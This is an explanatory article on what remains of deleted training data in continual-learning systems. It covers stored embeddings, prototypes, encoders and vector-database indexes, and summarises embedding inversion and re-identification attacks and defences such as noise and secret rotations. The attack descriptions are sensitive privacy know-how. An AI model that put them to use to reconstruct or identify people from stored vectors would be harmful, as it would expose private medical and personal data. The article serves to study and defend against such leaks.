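# Deleted training data in stored embeddings: what remains after unlearning, how deletion can be verified, and what erasure law requires

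## What a continual learner stores and where deleted data can remain

In many machine-learning systems, part of a neural network, the encoder, first turns each photo, recording or sentence into a list of numbers called its embedding (or feature vector). The later steps use only these numbers. Many operators delete the original and keep the embedding. If a person asks for erasure after their photo has been deleted, everything the operator computed from it is left to consider.

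Continual learning trains a model further as new data comes in, and machine unlearning removes data from a model afterwards. The two are hard to combine because continual learners usually discard their old records, which most unlearning methods need.

### A face as a list of numbers

In 2021 Apple described how the Photos app on its phones and computers recognises people. One network finds the faces and upper bodies in each picture. Separate encoders for faces and bodies then turn each crop into an embedding. The face encoder is trained to place crops of the same person close together and those of different people far apart, which lets the app treat a short distance between embeddings as a sign of the same person.

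The app periodically sorts these embeddings into clusters, typically overnight while the phone charges. At first, it represents each cluster by the running average of its members. The largest clusters become a gallery of known people. When a new colleague starts to appear in the pictures, the app soon adds a cluster for them without retraining the encoder, which Apple trained beforehand on other people's pictures, some of them from paid participants.

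Face ID, which unlocks the phone, deletes each face image as soon as it has calculated a "mathematical representation" of the face, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. It keeps the representation in encrypted form and adds newer ones as the face changes.

In both products, the encoder stays fixed while the stored embeddings change. Other systems must keep training the network itself. For example, a laboratory may need to retrain its model for sorting blood cells when it receives images from another hospital that uses different stains and microscopes.

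### Why training in stages needs something from the past

A network's skills lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and usually away from those that suited the old one. The network then rapidly loses what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that researchers in the 1980s first hoped the many small changes would cancel out, then found that they did not. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether poorly organised internal representations, rather than sequential training itself, are partly responsible.

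This kind of forgetting is not a substitute for deletion. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes facts that a language model no longer produces but still stores, and that further training can bring back.

The blunt remedy is to retrain from scratch on all the data, old and new. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to do this periodically despite the cost, but it means keeping everything. The usual alternative is replay, in which the operator mixes a little of the past into each new round of training. The network then minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

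$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{old}},$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error on whatever the replay buffer holds and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of language models, counts replay among the most common methods in practice and names storage and privacy as its limits.

### The kinds of stored state

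The buffer can hold other data instead of raw records. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, allows for raw examples, artificial examples and embeddings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) also lists averages and other statistics.

The encoder computes an embedding $h(x)$ from each record $x$. A buffer of embeddings holds pairs of $h(x)$ and a label, such as "lymphocyte". These pairs can be used to retrain the classifier that takes the embeddings as input, but not the encoder, which needs the raw records. The stored embeddings also become outdated when the encoder changes, because the new encoder would compute a different embedding for the same record.

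A prototype is more compact. It is the average embedding of all $N_c$ records in class $c$,

$$P_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in c} h(x),$$

and the system assigns a new record to the class with the nearest prototype. Some learners also keep the covariance, which describes how the embeddings spread around their average. Yang, Cao and Chen (2026), in *WiMoT*, do this for a sensor that recognises people's activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. For each activity in each room, or for each new user, the sensor stores a count, a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, and then drops the recordings. Later training may change the representation only by a linear map and a shift, from $z$ to $Az+b$. The mean then becomes $A\mu+b$ and the covariance $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, exactly as if the sensor had encoded the old recordings afresh. Yang and colleagues also prove that the stored statistics suffice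 to compute the squared error of a linear classifier on the discarded recordings. The sensor can therefore keep training against recordings that it no longer has.

Another option is the feature matrix, the sum of the outer products of all embeddings with themselves. With each embedding written as a row $f_j$ of $d$ numbers, it is

$$G = \sum_j f_j^{\top} f_j ,$$

a table of $d \times d$ numbers however many records went in. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning*, keep the inverse of this matrix, after adding a small constant $\gamma$ along its diagonal. Together with the labels it gives the best linear classifier in one formula,

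$$W = (G+\gamma I)^{-1}\sum_j f_j^{\top} y_j ,$$

where $y_j$ encodes the label of record $j$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The system needs no step-by-step training of the classifier and no old records.

The last kind of memory is a generator, a model that produces artificial examples of earlier data. *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) generates embeddings instead of images because embeddings are much easier to imitate. A generator can be very simple. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* (Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues, 2025) groups the embeddings from each hospital dataset into ten clusters, keeps the ten centres and draws artificial embeddings from a smooth distribution around them. After four datasets, the memory is 40 vectors.

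### Why embeddings pass for the private choice

Memory and privacy are the two reasons to store embeddings instead of images. In the system described in *Lifelong Compositional Feature Replays Beat Image Replays in Stream Learning* (Talbot, Zawar and colleagues, 2021), a stored example takes 3.6% of the space of the image. Talbot and colleagues name hospitals as a place where storing old training data may be undesirable.

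Papers on several applications treat storing raw data as a privacy risk or storing embeddings as a safeguard. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that storing raw samples may breach the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) calls a buffer of raw motion recordings a privacy exposure and contrasts it with compressed embeddings. *IncreFA* (2026), on tracing images to the AI model that made them, credits its bank of embeddings with "preventing data leakage". *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026), on detecting forged faces, includes a comparison table whose "Privacy" column marks a method "Yes" if it avoids storing raw face images directly.

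That column records what a system leaves out, but doesn't measure what the remaining numbers reveal. *Mitigating Spatio-Temporal Forgetting in Federated Continual Learning with Dynamic-Domain Clients* makes a more careful claim, that sharing class averages instead of raw samples reduces exposure but doesn't formally guarantee privacy. Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that nobody can fully reconstruct the dataset from their matrix and classifier, but this leaves open whether someone could learn a single fact about one person. Whether embeddings are more private than raw data depends on how well someone can reconstruct a record, or facts about it, from its embedding, a process called inversion.

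### What unlearning is meant to achieve

An erasure request is a person's demand that an organisation delete the data it holds about them. In the EU, Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to make one. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) treats such a request as covering both the database entry and its effect on any model trained with it. Whether the law requires both is a separate question.

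Suppose that Alice makes a request. Her records are the forget set, and everyone else's are the retained set. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if the operator had never used the forget set. The yardstick is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retained set alone. If $D$ is all the data, $D_e$ the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning procedure, the aim is

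$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_e) \simeq \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_e).$$

Exact unlearning provably matches the reference, while approximate unlearning is only meant to come close to it. The relation $\simeq$ has to allow for randomness in training, since two runs on the same data seldom give the same weights.

A continual learner often no longer has the raw retained set, so it cannot retrain on that set to produce a model against which to check its unlearning. The forget set may be missing too. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, note that most unlearning methods need one or both sets. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that unlearning without the retained set can be impossible in principle, because different datasets can produce the same trained model but require different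 models after the same deletion. Ordinary training can therefore discard information that a later deletion needs. For example, if a model stores only the largest number it has seen, the datasets {3, 9} and {8, 9} both leave it storing 9. After the 9 is deleted, the model should store 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the correct value cannot be worked out from the stored 9.

### Information and influence

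A stored object holds information about a record if someone can use the object to work out something about the record, such as whose face it showed or whether the patient was ill. The object carries the influence of a record if it would be different had the operator never used that record.

A system can hold information about a person without having been influenced by their data, and the reverse is also possible. A Face ID embedding holds information about the phone's owner, but the owner had no influence on the encoder, which Apple trained beforehand on images from other sources. Suppose a clinic trains its encoder on the scans of a thousand patients, including Alice. Her scan changes the weights a little, and so slightly changes the embeddings that the encoder later computes for other patients, but it is doubtful that anyone could read her diagnosis from those embeddings. A photo of Alice's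 brother, which the operator may be entitled to keep, can reveal something about her face even if the system never held a photo of her.

Tests for information try to extract it from embeddings, for example by inversion or with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings to find out what they contain. Tests for influence compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Membership inference, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data, has elements of both because it uses the record's influence on the model to infer a fact about a person. A system can pass one type of test and fail the other.

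The legal questions divide in a similar way. For a stored embedding, the first question is whether the numbers count as information about an identifiable person. For a model that Alice's data only influenced, the question is whether a duty to erase her data applies to the model.

### Four places where a deleted record can survive

The simplest remnant of a deleted record is its own embedding, stored in a replay buffer, a gallery or a search index. It is a single row and easy to delete if the operator can find it, which is not always possible. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), each memory entry consists of an embedding, the model's output scores, a class and a stage number. None of these fields records who the patient is. If a hospital has discarded the scans and kept no other link, it may be unable to tell which row belongs to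 a patient unless that patient supplies the scan again.

Deleted data can also remain in copies. Software that searches large numbers of embeddings builds index files, which may contain the vectors themselves or compressed versions of them. Backups preserve earlier versions of stored data, although a designer can exclude sensitive data from them, as Apple does with Face ID data in device backups. Some continual learners also need checkpoints, which are saved states of a model, to keep learning. Kumari and colleagues use the previous model as a teacher whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. If the teacher dates from before a deletion, the new model can inherit the influence of the deleted record. Checkpoints can also contain information about individuals. Apple trained its face encoder using one "anchor" for each person in the training set, a list of numbers that Apple interprets as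 the centre of that person's embeddings. A checkpoint from such training would normally include the anchors.

A third place where deleted data can remain is any average or matrix that includes the record. Deleting Alice's embedding does not change a class average already computed from it. How much the average reveals depends partly on how many records went into it, and with a single record the average is that record's embedding. The number of people behind these statistics can be small. One dataset used by Kumari and colleagues comes from six patients, and ten cluster centres represent its 592 training images. In the Wi-Fi sensor of Yang and colleagues, a stage may consist of one new user, and then the stored mean and covariance describe one person's movements. The hospital system in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* may use either a cluster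 centre or the real example nearest to it as a "prototype", so a prototype can be one patient's embedding.

Deleted data is hardest to remove from the encoder, and freezing the encoder does not erase the influence of the data that trained it. Yang and colleagues train the nonlinear part of their network on the first stage and then fix it, so data from the people recorded in that stage affects every embedding the sensor later computes. Huang and colleagues follow the common practice of tuning the encoder on part of the data before freezing it, and their deletion formula changes only the matrix and classifier built afterwards. If the encoder keeps training, the records' contributions become entangled because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the update from one record alters the effect of every record that follows.

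Alice's scan influences other people's embeddings through the encoder. Even if the clinic removes that influence from the encoder, the embeddings already in the buffer come from the old encoder, and the clinic cannot recompute them without the raw scans. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* mentions a network that converts stored embeddings to a new encoder's format without the raw data, but its input is the old embeddings, including any influence they carry from Alice's scan.

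The model's answers don't reliably show whether the encoder retains traces of deleted data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that models with equivalent outputs can encode different features, and that the difference can begin to matter once training resumes, as it always does for a continual learner. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) adds that later learning may reactivate representations that a deletion was supposed to remove.

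## What a stored embedding reveals about the person it came from

Suppose a clinic embeds a note about Alice in March and stores the vector. In June she asks for erasure, and the clinic makes its encoder unlearn her data. This changes the encoder but not the stored vector, which still encodes the same information about Alice.

Anyone who obtains that vector, even from a database that has marked it as deleted but left it on disk, could reconstruct all or part of the note. They could also infer a single fact, such as her diagnosis, without recovering the wording. Without reconstructing anything, they could recognise her by comparing the vector with one from another record that they know is hers. Whether the vector legally counts as personal data is a separate question.

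### How Vec2Text reconstructs a text

Much of the later work on text builds on Vec2Text, an attack that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). The attacker holds a vector $e$ and can send texts to the encoder $h$, but cannot look inside it. The aim is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \cos\big(h(x'), e\big),$$

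where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text works towards the answer in steps:

1. A language model that the attacker has trained on millions of texts and their embeddings turns $e$ into a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and produces a revised text.
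4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the experiments. The strongest version keeps several candidates at once and ranks them by their distance from $e$.

An attacker can check a guess at the original text without having a copy of it. Two different texts rarely share an embedding, so if the guess's embedding has a similarity of exactly 1 to the stored one, the attacker can conclude that the guess is right.

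Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from their embeddings. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidates raised this to 92%. They also tried hospital notes with invented names in place of the real ones. The attack recovered only 26% of these notes exactly but 89% of the full names, so a reconstruction with many errors can still identify the patient.

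*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main results using the published attack models. It also recovered some passwords from a real leak, although a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture.

### Current commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to two encoders sold as online services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and, for comparison, to GTR-base, an older open model that Morris and colleagues had attacked. They trained a new attack for each encoder on 8.8 million web passages, then tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. The table gives the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

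| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The 47.4% figure needs careful interpretation because the health-related texts are user instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "diagnosis", not patient records. Many may follow stock phrasings, which a language model can complete from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack on shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much the attack gets right by guessing. They also trained each attack only once, so small differences between encoders mean little, and they did not count how many names or numbers the attack recovered.

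The attack was also weaker than it could have been because it ran for at most five rounds and followed one candidate at a time. Morris and colleagues found that following several candidates produced between two and six times as many exact matches. An attacker who ran more rounds and followed more candidates would probably do better. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took a moderate amount of computing, about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

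### What access an attacker needs

Anyone can collect training pairs for a commercial encoder by paying for embeddings of their own texts. Morris and colleagues estimated that five million pairs would cost $35 at 2023 prices. A clinic's private encoder is harder to query, and the clinic may have retired the March version after unlearning. Several newer attacks need fewer training pairs.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, need only a small number of leaked pairs, each a text with its vector from the victim's encoder. The attacker starts with a different encoder and trains a model to turn that encoder's embeddings back into text, using public data. What remains is to translate the victim's vectors into the attacker's space. If the rows of $E_V$ are the victim's embeddings of the leaked texts and the rows of $E_A$ are the attacker's embeddings of the same texts, the best linear translation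 in the least-squares sense is

$$W = (E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A .$$

The attacker multiplies any other stolen vector by $W$ and decodes the result, without sending a single query to the victim's encoder.

Chen and colleagues scored the reconstructions with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence survives on a scale of 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, the attack scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. The same decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so the translation lost fairly little. Vec2Text scored below 20 with the same pairs. Chen and colleagues also describe a single leaked pair as enough for a partly successful attack, but that attack scored only about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors.

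The attack in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also works without querying the victim's encoder. The attacker uses a small leaked set to train a substitute encoder, then develops the inversion on the substitute.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires queries to the victim's encoder during the attack, but no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings and no training in advance. A general-purpose language model proposes sentences. The attacker fits a linear map from their own embedding space to the victim's, updates it as the encoder returns embeddings, and uses it to choose which proposals to pursue. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) generates the text from the vector with a model that fills in masked words, without repeatedly re-embedding guesses.

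*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared six text attacks, including Vec2Text, ALGEN and Zero2Text, and found that every one needs either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. A stranger who steals only a file of vectors is therefore poorly placed to recover the text, but the clinic, or anyone who copies its whole system, has what the attacks need. Retiring the March encoder does not help much if the clinic still has a thousand other patients' notes from that time together with their vectors, because ALGEN needs such pairs.

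### Where text inversion is weak

Length is the clearest obstacle to recovering text from an embedding, which has the same number of entries whether it represents a sentence or a page. On an earlier OpenAI encoder, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, the reconstructions shared few word sequences with the originals but still scored 51.5 out of 100 for vocabulary overlap. Half the words of a medical letter may be enough to reveal what it is about. Search systems also tend to split long documents into passages before embedding them, which brings each text closer to the length at which recovery works well.

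The figures for computer code suggest that text unlike an attack's training data is also harder to recover. But this gives a clinic little protection, because the attack by Morris and colleagues recovered patients' names from embeddings of hospital notes after being trained on Wikipedia passages.

An attacker may also not know which encoder produced the vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify an encoder used by a search system. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query through local copies of the likely encoders, and compares the documents returned. A difference rules a candidate out. Odd queries, such as strings of random letters, can separate the candidates quickly. The method assumes that the documents are public and that the true encoder is among the candidates. A hospital that trained its own encoder and searches its own files would meet neither condition.

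### Faces, and the layers in between

Attacks on image embeddings also search for an input that gives the right output. In the general form that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey, the attacker looks for the image

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(h(x'), e\big) + \lambda\, R(x'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch with the stored vector, $R$ penalises pictures that do not look natural, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Newer attacks replace $R$ with an image generator and search only among the pictures it can produce. The survey describes one from 2026, DiffMI, that targets face-recognition embeddings. It takes a ready-made generator and adjusts the generator's input until the resulting face has nearly the stored embedding. The attacker does not have to train anything for the particular encoder. The output is a realistic face with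 the same identity, but the generator supplies whatever the embedding lacks, so a sharp picture is no proof that the vector contained all its details.

Other attacks reconstruct training data from a trained model rather than from a stored vector. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note the criticism that the classic versions of these attacks recover only a representative image for each class. A stored vector comes from one record, so that criticism is no reason to think the person it came from is safe.

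A continual learner that keeps training its network's later layers has to store activations, the numbers that pass between layers, from a point before those layers instead of final embeddings. These activations usually reveal more about the image than final embeddings do. Suppose an early layer produces $a_1$ from the image and the following layers compute $a_2 = f(a_1)$. Anyone who holds $a_1$ and the network can calculate $a_2$, so every attack on $a_2$ also works on $a_1$. But $a_1$ cannot be calculated from $a_2$ if $f$ discards information, and image networks discard a lot. Early activations typically still form a grid that preserves the picture's layout, edges and colours, while later ones summarise what the picture contains.

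Most of the evidence comes from split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Zhou and colleagues report that splitting the network later removes more fine detail, but that the effect depends on the architecture and the task, so a later split does not guarantee privacy. One attack in their survey recovers faithful images from activations that a defence had already perturbed. Another uses only the phone's part of the network and the running averages that many networks store, so it needs no sample images. An operator that stores a replay buffer next to its model has everything the second attack needs.

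The final embedding from a face encoder retains less information about the photograph than an early activation does, but this late layer is not safer in every respect, because training makes identity especially easy to extract from it.

### Inferring a fact and recognising a person

An attacker can try to infer Alice's diagnosis by embedding the notes of patients whose diagnoses are known, training a linear probe on those vectors and applying it to hers. A yes-or-no fact takes far less information to recover than a whole note, so her diagnosis may still be exposed even if her note can't be reconstructed. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 work that inferred demographic traits directly from text embeddings.

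Recognition is easier still for faces, because face encoders are built for it. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by the distance between their embeddings. Someone with the same encoder, a stored vector and a new photo of Alice can use that distance to judge whether the vector came from a photo of her. With text, an attacker who suspects what a note says can embed the suspected wording and compare it with the stored vector. A similarity of 1 confirms the guess. If the wording is slightly off, the attacker can still try several versions and see which comes closest.

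*Direct Discrepancy Replay*, the April 2026 paper on detecting forged faces, measured how often replayed material can be linked to a person. Its own method stores 50 image-sized maps for each type of forgery, and no faces. The maps describe how fakes differ from real faces, and the method blends them with new real faces during later training. After the first stage of training, the researchers tested the replay material from four methods with ArcFace, a standard face-recognition model, using a threshold that accepts 0.1% of false matches. ArcFace linked 27.3% and 24.2% of items to identities in the earlier data for two methods that keep selected images, 5.9% for one that stores perturbations, and 3.9% for the maps.

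The maps clearly expose less than stored images, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret. ArcFace failed to link about three quarters of the material from methods that store actual images, possibly because many of those images are forgeries, so a failed link does not mean that the material contains no face. The comparison also lacks a set of unrelated faces to show how many links arise by chance. *Direct Discrepancy Replay* calls these measurements proxies for privacy. They cover only images and maps, and a buffer of face embeddings would be more exposed to this kind of matching because face recognisers compare embeddings directly.

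### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of the vector before storing or releasing it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its former value. Seputis and Langerak got a similar benefit from rounding each entry to eight bits. Both tests used attacks designed for unprotected vectors.

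Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, published in August, designed an attack for the noisy case. They first explain why plain Vec2Text breaks down. An attacker who queries the protected system gets noise on both sides of the comparison. If $z$ is the clean target, $\hat{x}$ the current guess and $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2$ the two lots of noise, the corrector sees

$$(z+\epsilon_1) - (h(\hat{x})+\epsilon_2) = \big(z-h(\hat{x})\big) + (\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2).$$

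With 768 entries and noise of 0.01, the last term has a length of about 0.39, compared with 1 for a typical normalised embedding. As the guesses improve, the useful term shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector ends up adjusting its guesses to fit the noise.

Their remedy is a network $g$ that cleans each vector before the comparison. Training such a network would normally take clean vectors as examples, which the attacker does not have. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, gets round this. For a noisy vector $y$ with $d$ entries and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

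$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(y)-z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g(y)-y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,g(y)\big] - d\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{div}\,g$ measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The left side is the error that the attacker wants to reduce. The right side contains only noisy vectors and $\sigma$, which the attacker can estimate to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

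The GTR-base results are BLEU scores, which measure shared word sequences, here out of 100. Vec2Text scored 62.5 on unprotected vectors. On noisy vectors it scored only 19.2, even after training on noisy examples, while the new attack scored 48.8, or 78% of the unprotected figure. On medical exam questions, a type of text absent from its training data, the new attack scored 48.7, compared with 66.9 without noise. With the noise doubled to 0.02, the score was still 39.7. These tests covered texts of up to 32 tokens, and on news stories even the attack on clean vectors scored only about 10.

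The attack also requires querying the protected system, and Wang and colleagues used up to seven million texts to train the attack. Noise therefore still hinders someone who has only the stolen vectors, but it is much less effective against someone who has copied the encoder, because they can add the noise to their own examples.

An operator that adds fresh noise each time it releases a vector still has the clean vector in storage, and anyone who receives the same record many times can average the noise away. Adding the noise once, before storage, avoids both problems.

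### Secret rotations and noise aimed at one concept

Another defense multiplies every vector by a secret rotation matrix $Q$. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so $(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a\cdot b$ and searches return the same results. An attacker who knows only the public encoder can no longer compare guesses with the stored vectors.

A secret rotation stops protecting the embeddings once enough pairs leak. A rotation is a linear map, so ALGEN's matrix $W$ can account for it along with the translation between encoders. For vectors with 768 entries, 768 linearly independent pairs of original and rotated vectors determine the rotation matrix $Q$ completely. Chen and colleagues did not test a secret rotation, but they tested a watermark that applies a linear transformation to the embeddings. Neither the watermark nor the noise-based defences they tried stopped their attack.

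Tsai and colleagues aim the noise at whatever the data owner considers sensitive, such as names or illnesses. They take sentences that mention the concept, make copies without those words, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from as few entries of the embedding as possible. This gives each entry $i$ a sensitivity score $m_i$. The noise $\eta$ then follows a distribution whose density is proportional to

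$$\exp\!\Big(-\varepsilon\sqrt{\eta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\eta}\Big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(m_1+\delta,\dots,m_n+\delta),$$

where $n$ is the number of entries, $\varepsilon$ sets the overall strength and $\delta$ is one millionth. Sensitive entries get most of the noise. Across six datasets and three encoders, this leaked less of the chosen information than two methods that spread noise evenly, and the embeddings remained more useful.

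The method has a formal privacy guarantee, but the guarantee uses a distance based on the same scores. An entry with a score of zero gets almost no noise, and its guarantee, measured in ordinary distance, is a thousand times weaker than that of an entry with a score of one. This is intentional and works as long as the scores are right, but a fact that nobody listed as sensitive in advance has little protection later.

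Tsai and colleagues tested their defence against Vec2Text and two older attacks, none of which removes the noise first. Wang and colleagues' denoiser assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every entry, so an attacker would have to adapt it to this defence. It is not known how well an adapted version would work.

Search and recognition both rely on the distances between vectors, so noise mild enough to keep a search system working also leaves recognition largely intact. With noise of 0.01, Wang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.92 between noisy and clean embeddings on GTR-base and 0.97 on a second encoder. Rotating the stored embeddings doesn't prevent the operator from recognizing Alice, because the operator holds the rotation $Q$ and can apply it to the embedding of a new photo of her before comparing it with the stored ones.

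## Deleting an embedding from an index, a buffer and its backups

Deleting Alice's embedding from a plain replay buffer is simple once the operator has found it. The buffer is a table with one row per record, and no row depends on another, so the operator writes a new file without her row and deletes the old one. Any training checkpoint that includes a copy of the buffer needs the same change. So do backups, but a backup is often one large archive, and the operator may prefer to let it expire rather than rewrite it. If the operator restores that archive before it expires, Alice's row comes back. The operator can therefore keep a list of deleted record numbers and delete those rows again after every restore.

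Deleting a file doesn't necessarily erase its bytes. Flash drives spread wear by moving data between cells, and they have spare cells that ordinary software can't address. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in a July 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that overwriting can therefore miss earlier copies. NIST prefers wiping a whole drive to wiping part of one, but a clinic can't do that while the drive holds other patients' records. For cloud storage, where the customer can't access the physical drive, NIST says destroying an encryption key may be the only workable method.

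A vector database has the same problems with files and backups, and its search index adds another.

### How a graph index works

Comparing a query with every stored vector takes too long in a large collection, so vector databases use an index that finds most of the nearest vectors without checking them all. The most common type is the hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW. Each vector is a node with links to a limited number of its near neighbours. The bottom layer of the graph contains every node, and each layer above contains fewer. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked node closest to the query. When no linked node is closer, the search continues one layer down. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

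Removing a node can break the path to other nodes. *A Topology-Aware Localized Update Strategy for Graph-Based ANN Index* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every search starts at node $v_0$ and the only route to the right answer, $v_6$, passes through $v_1$. Deleting $v_1$ leaves $v_6$ in the database, but no search can reach it. The usual repair links $v_0$ directly to the nodes that $v_1$ pointed to, then drops any links over $v_0$'s limit.

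The hard part is finding $v_0$, because these indexes usually store only outgoing links. The entry for $v_1$ lists the nodes it links to but not the nodes that link to it, so finding those requires scanning the whole index. When Yu and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the vectors in three datasets and inserted as many new ones, only 4% to 13% of the nodes needed repair, but existing methods read the entire file to find them.

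The repair can also create too many links. If 32 nodes point to the deleted one and it points to 32 others, connecting them all could add as many as $32^2 = 1{,}024$ links. *In-Place Updates of a Graph Index for Streaming Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Xu, Manohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that takes less computation for DiskANN, a related graph index. Before deleting a vector, the method searches for it and records which of the visited nodes link to it. Each of those nodes then gets at most three replacement links. The search can miss some incoming links, which then point to a missing node until a later scan removes them.

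### Lazy deletion, eager deletion and rebuilding

Most databases avoid immediate repairs by using soft deletion, also called lazy or logical deletion. If $P$ is the set of vectors, $N$ their links and $F$ the set of entries marked as deleted, the answer to a query $q$ becomes

$$\text{SEARCH}(q, P, N) \setminus F .$$

One way to delete a vector from a graph index is to mark its node as deleted. The search still passes through marked nodes but leaves them out of the results. Eager deletion removes the vectors and all links to them. Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining vectors. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared the three methods on HNSW by repeatedly deleting vectors and inserting the same number of new ones.

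| Method | The deleted vector | Speed of deletion | Search accuracy over repeated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Stays in the index with a mark | Fastest | Keeps falling |
| Eager | Leaves the index with its links | Faster than rebuilding for small batches | Falls, then levels off |
| Rebuilding | Is left out of the new index | Slow for small, frequent batches | Returns to its original level |

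In one test, Yamashita and colleagues wanted the index to include the true nearest vector in its top ten results at least 84% of the time. Eager deletion levelled off at about 82%. The most efficient method that met the target alternated lazy deletion with rebuilding.

That schedule depends on search accuracy, not on how long a deleted vector has been in the index. Xu and colleagues report that operators typically rebuild after 10% to 20% of the nodes have been deleted. Alice's vector therefore stays in the index until enough other vectors have been deleted to trigger a rebuild. Rebuilding after every request is impractical for a very large index, because building one for a billion vectors took two days on 32 processor cores and up to 1.1 terabytes of memory.

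### When current databases remove the vector

The *Optimizer* page of the Qdrant database's documentation explains that Qdrant divides a collection into segments and at first only marks entries as deleted. With the example settings, it rebuilds a segment of at least 1,000 entries once more than 20% of them are marked. In a segment of 100,000 vectors, Alice's vector could therefore remain until more than 20,000 have been deleted. It may disappear earlier, because Qdrant also drops deleted entries whenever it rebuilds a segment for another reason, such as a changed index configuration. An operator that wants faster removal can lower both thresholds.

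Weaviate's *Vector index* describes a clean-up that runs every 300 seconds by default. It removes tombstones, the records that mark deleted objects, from the HNSW index. Operators can cap how many tombstones it handles per cycle, so a large batch of deletions may take several cycles.

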